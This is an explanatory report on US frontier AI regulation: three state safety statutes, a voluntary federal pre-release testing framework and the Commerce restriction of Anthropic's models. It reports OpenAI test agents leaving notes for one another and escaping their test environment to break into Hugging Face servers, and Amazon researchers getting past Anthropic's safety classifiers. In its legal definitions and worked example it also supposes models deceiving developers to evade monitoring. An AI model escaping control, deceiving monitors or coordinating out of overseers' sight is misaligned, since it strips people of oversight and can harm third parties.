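# How AI Companies and the US Government Have Responded to Unsettled Safety Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

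## What must frontier AI developers in the United States do by law?

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). As of December 2026, no federal statute sets general safety requirements for these companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own statutes. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

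A general safety requirement applies to a developer because of what its model could do, regardless of how anyone uses the model. Many American laws already apply to particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration may regulate a company that sells software for diagnosing disease, and the Federal Trade Commission may act against one that deceives its customers. Neither form of oversight requires a developer to find out, before release, whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

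A mandatory measure is a safety step that a law or a legally binding order requires. A voluntary measure is one that no law requires and that a developer can skip without a legal penalty for the omission itself. A legislature can make a voluntary measure mandatory by penalizing companies that break a promise they made freely, and all three states have done roughly that.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. A voluntary agreement between companies and a federal agency does not preempt state law.

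### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and publishing what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let anyone who copied them run the model. Eight more companies joined that September. No statute required the companies to keep these promises, and researchers have since graded how well they did.

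President Biden added a binding requirement on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each complete 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in a little under twelve days. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, their protection of the model's weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. The order did not require them to fix or hold back a model that did badly on those tests.

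President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI innovation. No general federal duty replaced the one that lapsed. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up federal testing of frontier models, but the testing is voluntary. Biden's figure of 10^26 remains in use because the states copied it.

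### How the state laws came about

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 was intended to put the report's recommendations into law. The analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he argued that California should shape policy beyond its borders "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

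New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is narrower than the bill first introduced. That bill would have required large developers to retain outside auditors, but lawmakers later removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text also contains no ban on releasing a dangerous model. A dropped provision, described in an earlier MultiState article, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they had themselves determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis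 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act takes California's text and restores an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), describes it as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common regulatory model. The second description fits the definitions better, since long passages of the three statutes match almost word for word. The laws differ in their deadlines, paperwork and audits.

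### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so the bill covers a model that took 9 x 10^25 operations to train and another 2 x 10^25 to fine-tune, for a total of 1.1 x 10^26. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers of such models, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with little revenue would not have these duties, even if it had raised billions from investors and its model was highly capable.

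All three laws aim at "catastrophic risk", which they define in the same terms. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
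- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer's central duty is to publish a safety policy, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", explaining which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. California requires the framework to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides how to address each topic. For instance, it must describe its approach to outside risk assessment, but California does not tell it which assessments to commission.

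A large developer must then comply with the policy it wrote, and failing to do so is itself a violation. It may revise the policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators acted because they found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". But a company that writes precise, demanding commitments takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague ones, so the law should be more reliable at getting developers to write policies than at strengthening weak ones.

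Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. About every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

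Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with model weights, but only if these result in death or bodily injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. These provisions alone would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been harmed.

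The California Legislature's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* compare as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Model: more than 10^26 training operations. Large developer: more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
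| Published safety policy | Large developers, since January 1, 2026 | Large developers, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident-reporting deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule |
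| Independent audits | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | As in California, plus protection for any employee who discloses a violation in good faith |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
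| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except for the safety policy and audits |

In each state, the main penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue to impose them. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face these penalties.

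Registration in New York and Illinois is the legal requirement closest to a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not whether its models are safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York has done the most to set up enforcement. It gave the job to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor had also raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according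 to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is hard to predict how strictly any of the three states will enforce its law. California's first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until January 1, 2027, and it will be anonymized.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has $600 million in revenue in each calendar year from 2025 on. It trained one model with 2 x 10^26 operations, released it in the summer of 2026, and offers it in all three states. In each state, the model is a frontier model because it used twice the threshold amount of computation, and the company is a large frontier developer because its revenue is $100 million above the threshold.

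In December 2026, the company has duties only under California law. It must have a published safety policy, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It should have published a transparency report with risk summaries when it released the model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services its summaries of internal-use risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, notify its risk staff of their whistleblower rights, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York and Illinois require nothing yet, though the company should be preparing its New York registration, due by January 1.

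The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027. New York requires the company to file a disclosure statement, pay a share of the new office's costs, and publish a safety policy. The company can probably use its California policy for New York too, since the topics are the same, but New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. Illinois requires a disclosure statement, a fee, and whistleblower protections like California's. Both states require incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Neither requires a transparency report on the summer model unless the company substantially modifies it, because that duty arises only with a new deployment.

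If the company releases another model in 2027, Illinois will expect it to summarize the risk assessments made under its safety policy, even though Illinois won't require a safety policy until 2028. This company already has one because California requires it.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, the company establishes that its model has been deceiving its engineers to escape monitoring, in a way that meets the statutory definition but poses no imminent danger to life. The company must report this to New York and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 7. It has until January 19 to report to California. If someone's life were in imminent danger, all three laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

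In January 2028 the Illinois safety policy and audit duties begin, while the California and New York duties continue. The company must retain an independent auditor each year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company substantially complied with the Illinois rules on safety policies, transparency reports and the audit itself. The audit covers compliance with the statute and with the company's own safety policy, but the law does not require the auditor to certify that the model is safe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

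The penalties are small for a company of this size. A $1 million penalty is about 0.17 percent of its annual revenue, and a $3 million one is 0.5 percent. Publicity from a lawsuit or a critical audit might cost it more, though that is a guess.

If revenue fell to $400 million in 2027, the company would stop being a large developer in 2028. It would no longer have to publish a safety policy, register or commission audits. It would still have to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk, and it still could not retaliate against whistleblowers in California or Illinois.

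### What is unsettled

The largest open question is whether there will be a federal duty at all. Congress could follow the state laws, which require developers to publish a policy, follow it, and report what goes wrong. It could go further and set a standard of care that a developer must meet regardless of its own policy. It could also leave the matter to voluntary testing and the states.

It is also unclear who would enforce such a duty. The revoked Biden order required developers to report to the Commerce Department. New York uses a financial regulator, while California and Illinois use emergency-management agencies, and in all three states the attorney general enforces the law in court. An emergency agency is well suited to receiving incident reports, but judging whether a developer's tests were adequate requires staff who understand frontier models. Any federal enforcer would need such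 staff too.

A federal law could differ most from the three state laws in the power to stop a release. None of the state laws expressly lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. The closest they come is letting the attorney general seek a civil penalty after a company releases a model that its own policy rules out as too risky. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models.

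The same draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft from June would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither had become law by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three state laws let a developer meet state duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it covers the whole act, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits. The designated standard may be a guidance document, so non-binding federal guidance could become enforceable under state law once a developer opted into it.

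Whether the state laws survive will depend on how Congress words any preemption clause. If a federal law set only a minimum, the $600 million developer would have to meet the federal requirement as well as those of the three states. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, the company could keep, rewrite or remove its safety policy, and no frontier safety law would require it to explain its decision.

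## How does the federal government's voluntary testing of frontier models work?

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a developer can voluntarily give federal officials access to an unreleased frontier model for up to 30 days. The developer and the officials then choose together which outside organizations, called trusted partners, will get the model early. The National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides how good at hacking a model must be to qualify.

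The detailed terms are in a separate document, the federal testing framework, which officials finished by August 1 and went over with a group of companies on August 4. The White House has not published it. The order's text shows what Trump told officials to design, but most of what outsiders know about the finished framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Why the administration changed its approach

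The White House still defended Trump's earlier deregulation when it issued the June order. Its fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's cooperation with industry.

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have done the most to change officials' minds. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a small number of organizations access to Mythos because it considered the model too good at finding cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in, to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026). A bank with early access to such a model could find and fix the flaws in its own systems before a criminal could use the model to find them and rob the bank. Anthropic gave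 defenders this head start on its own initiative, and the June order made a similar head start part of federal policy.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the ability of Mythos and similar systems to "supercharge hackers" had caused a stir among American officials and companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from 2024. On May 5, the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents this as a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

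At the same time, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, was discussing a stronger plan that would require the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials publicly went further, comparing the coming system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

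Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, after the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

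Twelve days later he privately signed a very similar text. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also includes the Secretary of Commerce among the officials to consult, while the draft bypassed the Secretary and named the head of the department's standards institute. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought Sacks had delayed the order but changed little else in it.

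Suppose a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on October 1. The earliest the government's access could start would have been July 3 under the draft, is September 1 under the signed order, and would have been September 17 under the 14-day proposal. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day review might have held a model back until its successor was nearly ready. The signed order's 30-day window shortens the possible delay, but it also gives government testers a third of the time to find problems.

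### The four steps in section 3

Section 3 of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services. They had to consult the White House's cyber and technology officials and the Commerce Department. Some of these bodies have since competed for control of the reviews.

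The agencies first develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order mentions no other kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The state laws set their threshold in training operations, which a developer can count in advance. A threshold based on measured ability should track the danger better, since training operations don't reliably predict how well a model can hack. But the federal threshold is classified, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets it. The firm adds that the public will not get to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Under the order, officials share their assessments with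 developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. The developer has to start the process because section 3 gives officials no power to demand a model. The order assigns the "determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. This could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both.

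The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and argues that no outsider can catch the NSA's errors if the same official writes the standard and applies it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for funding. The federation accepts that this would take more time and resources. The extra time could be a problem because the review lasts at most 30 days.

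**Government access.** If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, and the public may get it later, so news reports can mislead when they describe the period as 30 days before release, as they often do. In the example above, if the partners received the model on October 1 and the public received it on October 15, the government would have first had access 44 days before the public release. The order doesn't set the length of time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

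Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Those protections matter to a developer because it is handing over its most valuable unreleased product. Ropes & Gray advised companies to study the terms closely before opting in. The order does not list the tests that officials should run during the 30 days or set a passing standard, and section 3 does not let officials stop a release based on the results.

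**Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose the partners together. The stated purposes are to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. These provisions suggest that partners would use a model to find flaws in their systems, and the clearinghouse would help coordinate repairs before attackers get a model of similar ability.

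The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, so a few officials and developers decide which companies get early access to the strongest model and a commercial advantage over competitors without it. Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered system for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, to publish criteria based on what an organization does.

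### How far the ban on licensing goes

Section 3(c) is the administration's main assurance that testing will stay voluntary. It provides that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

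The assurance covers only what "this section" authorizes, so it does not forbid an agency from restricting a model under some other law. Section 5(a) confirms this by leaving intact "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The White House's fact sheet paraphrases the clause without the words "in this section", which makes the assurance seem to apply to the whole order.

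The difference mattered in practice within ten days. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an export-control power to issue a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models, as Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) recounts. Section 3(c) did not prevent the directive, whether or not it was a proper use of export controls.

A developer also could not enforce the clause in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable against the government. Trump or a later president could amend the order, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless of the order.

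Voluntary testing could become hard to refuse even without any new legal power. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become de facto standards, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. Cooksey reported the same fear in the technology industry. The fear seems reasonable, because a developer deciding whether to decline a review would have to consider that the government had recently restricted a competitor's models by other means.

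### What companies saw in August

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. The official would not describe the framework's contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on an earlier draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the attendees and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

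The text may not have been final. Forlini (2026) wrote that the companies were reviewing a "current draft", although the official had called the framework complete a day earlier.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, relying on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The table separates their account and Nolan's from the text of the order.

| | What the June order provides | What unnamed sources told reporters about the framework |
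|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, with no exemption for open models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who reviews | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of access before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a model close to public release |
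| Security | "Appropriate" protections, with no details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | No names; unclear whether foreign governments could qualify |
| Publication | The benchmark is classified; no requirement to publish the framework | No plan to publish |

The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's. It could be broader in one respect, because "national security risks" could include help with biological or chemical weapons, while the order refers only to cyber capabilities. It would be narrower in another, because it covers only closed, state-of-the-art models. Axios and Nolan both report that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer whose model is good but somewhat behind the leaders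 would have trouble telling whether the framework applied to it. Axios's sources thought many such companies would be left out.

The exclusion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is probably the best supported of the reported terms. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting these models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exclusion.

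Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. If officials find a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release should matter more. Nolan adds that the exclusion applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Including them might have made little difference, though, because a Chinese company would have obvious reasons not to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA. American developers of open models complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

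Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but it is unclear from public accounts whose employees this means. Nolan takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict what a company does with its model internally before any release, which none of the three state laws does directly. But the phrase could also refer to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk when the government receives a model, and limiting which officials could open it would be a fairly routine way to provide that.

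Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Late testing is more informative because further training can change what a model can do. But it also leaves developers little time to fix any problems the tests find, and their own engineers may have been using the model for months by then.

A review just before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

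### The dispute over secrecy

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to release the framework, citing three people familiar with the discussions. The administration has said little publicly to defend this plan. The official who announced the framework's completion said only that the White House was not going to "broadcast" material "to everyone" merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios.

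There are better reasons for secrecy. If the test questions became public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks the NSA can measure. A description of where the government stores unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal one. Companies may also share more if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets. These are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified, as the order already does, and to remove some passages from the framework. They do not explain why the public cannot know who may become a trusted partner or what a company agrees to when it takes part.

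Critics have mostly accepted that distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, concedes that "there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" but asks for the release of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The nonprofit organized the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and 28 organizations signed it, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The signers argued that secrecy would erode public trust, put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and leave Congress to write AI legislation without seeing the administration's plan.

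The signatories do not all want the same policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firmer federal rules. The group's president, Brad Carson, compared the framework to bank regulation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). He argued that outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation, and depositors need to know that their bank must meet strong standards. Similarly, he said, a rulebook can restrain AI companies only if outsiders know what is in it.

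The comparison may give the framework too much credit. Bank regulators can penalize a bank that breaks the rules, but reporters have learned of no standard in the framework for when a model is safe enough to release, and no penalty for releasing one that is not. The framework seems to be mostly a procedure for sharing and handling models. Publishing it would help outsiders judge whether the process is fair and whether officials follow it, but outsiders would still need test results to judge the models.

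The June order may have made federal testing less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

By contrast, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, argues that the order gives officials too much power. In June, according to Lennett, he called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to influence many other aspects of AI, including content. In August he told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

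Thierer's label is too strong for section 3 alone, because a developer can legally release a model without submitting it. It fits a developer's overall situation better, because the government can restrict models under other laws and has not said what would satisfy it. Keeping the terms of participation secret makes his charge harder to rebut. If the framework really leaves companies free to decline, publishing those terms would be an easy way to show it.

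Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the limits of executive power, filed requests for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued four federal bodies for the text, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department. The group also wants the terms of participation, the names of the participants, the criteria for granting access to models, and the legal authority for the program. It is not asking for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

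Its complaint argues that the documents would be useless if the case moved at the usual pace, because several rounds of models would go through the process before a court ruled. It also contrasts the government's silence with the public reporting that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. Safety researchers could learn from both, but they cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the failure those reports describe.

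The complaint's point about legal authority is harder to assess. Protect Democracy is right that the government has not named a statute that supports the framework, but agencies generally need less authority to accept something a company offers than to demand it. The lack of a named statute would become a serious problem if developers could not really refuse.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners. The White House does not appear to have released the text since then.

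### Which models have gone through the process

In the clearest public confirmation of this testing, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. He called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

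The order seems to apply to models like Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, with suitable tools and access, can discover and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have disclosed whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

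The review appears not to have followed the framework from start to finish. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 30 days after the White House went over the framework with companies. A full 30-day review would have had to begin by the day of that meeting, and starting that day would have left no time for trusted partners to use the model before everyone else. The review may have been shorter, or it may have started under existing testing arrangements. The second possibility would fit a Semafor report that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

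There is no public evidence that the review changed Astra or its safeguards. OpenAI's overview describes stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation during development, and monitoring of the model's behavior, but does not mention the federal review. The company may have made all of these changes for its own reasons, or officials may have privately asked for some of them.

It is unclear how many other models have gone through the process, because the government had not disclosed the participating companies when Protect Democracy sued. Anthropic had worked with federal officials before the framework existed. On June 9, it launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in what it described as a collaboration with the US government. That day it also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public. This was close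 to the staged release that the June order describes, but the Commerce Department still issued a directive covering both models three days later.

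## How did the government restrict models while testing was officially voluntary?

Within a month of the June order, federal officials had limited access to new models from two companies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models or risk criminal penalties. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI faced no stated penalty for refusing, but it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models.

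### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and OpenAI already ran early-access programs for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organizations used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. According to Quartz (2026), the two companies had decided for themselves whom to admit.

At the end of April, before the June order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Either the White House dropped its objection or Anthropic went ahead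 anyway.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each Fable conversation for dangerous requests. When they block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities.

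Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Officials and Anthropic spoke by phone on Friday, June 12, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without an individual license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted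 to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said it received no specific details of the concern. Within hours it had disabled both models worldwide, while its other models stayed on sale.

### How export law reached users inside the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Because information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border, the regulations include a rule on "deemed exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

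Suppose a French engineer works in Chicago on a temporary visa. If Fable is controlled technology and letting someone use it counts as releasing it, then Anthropic exports Fable to France whenever the engineer asks it a question. A French colleague with a green card can use it freely, because the rule does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign.

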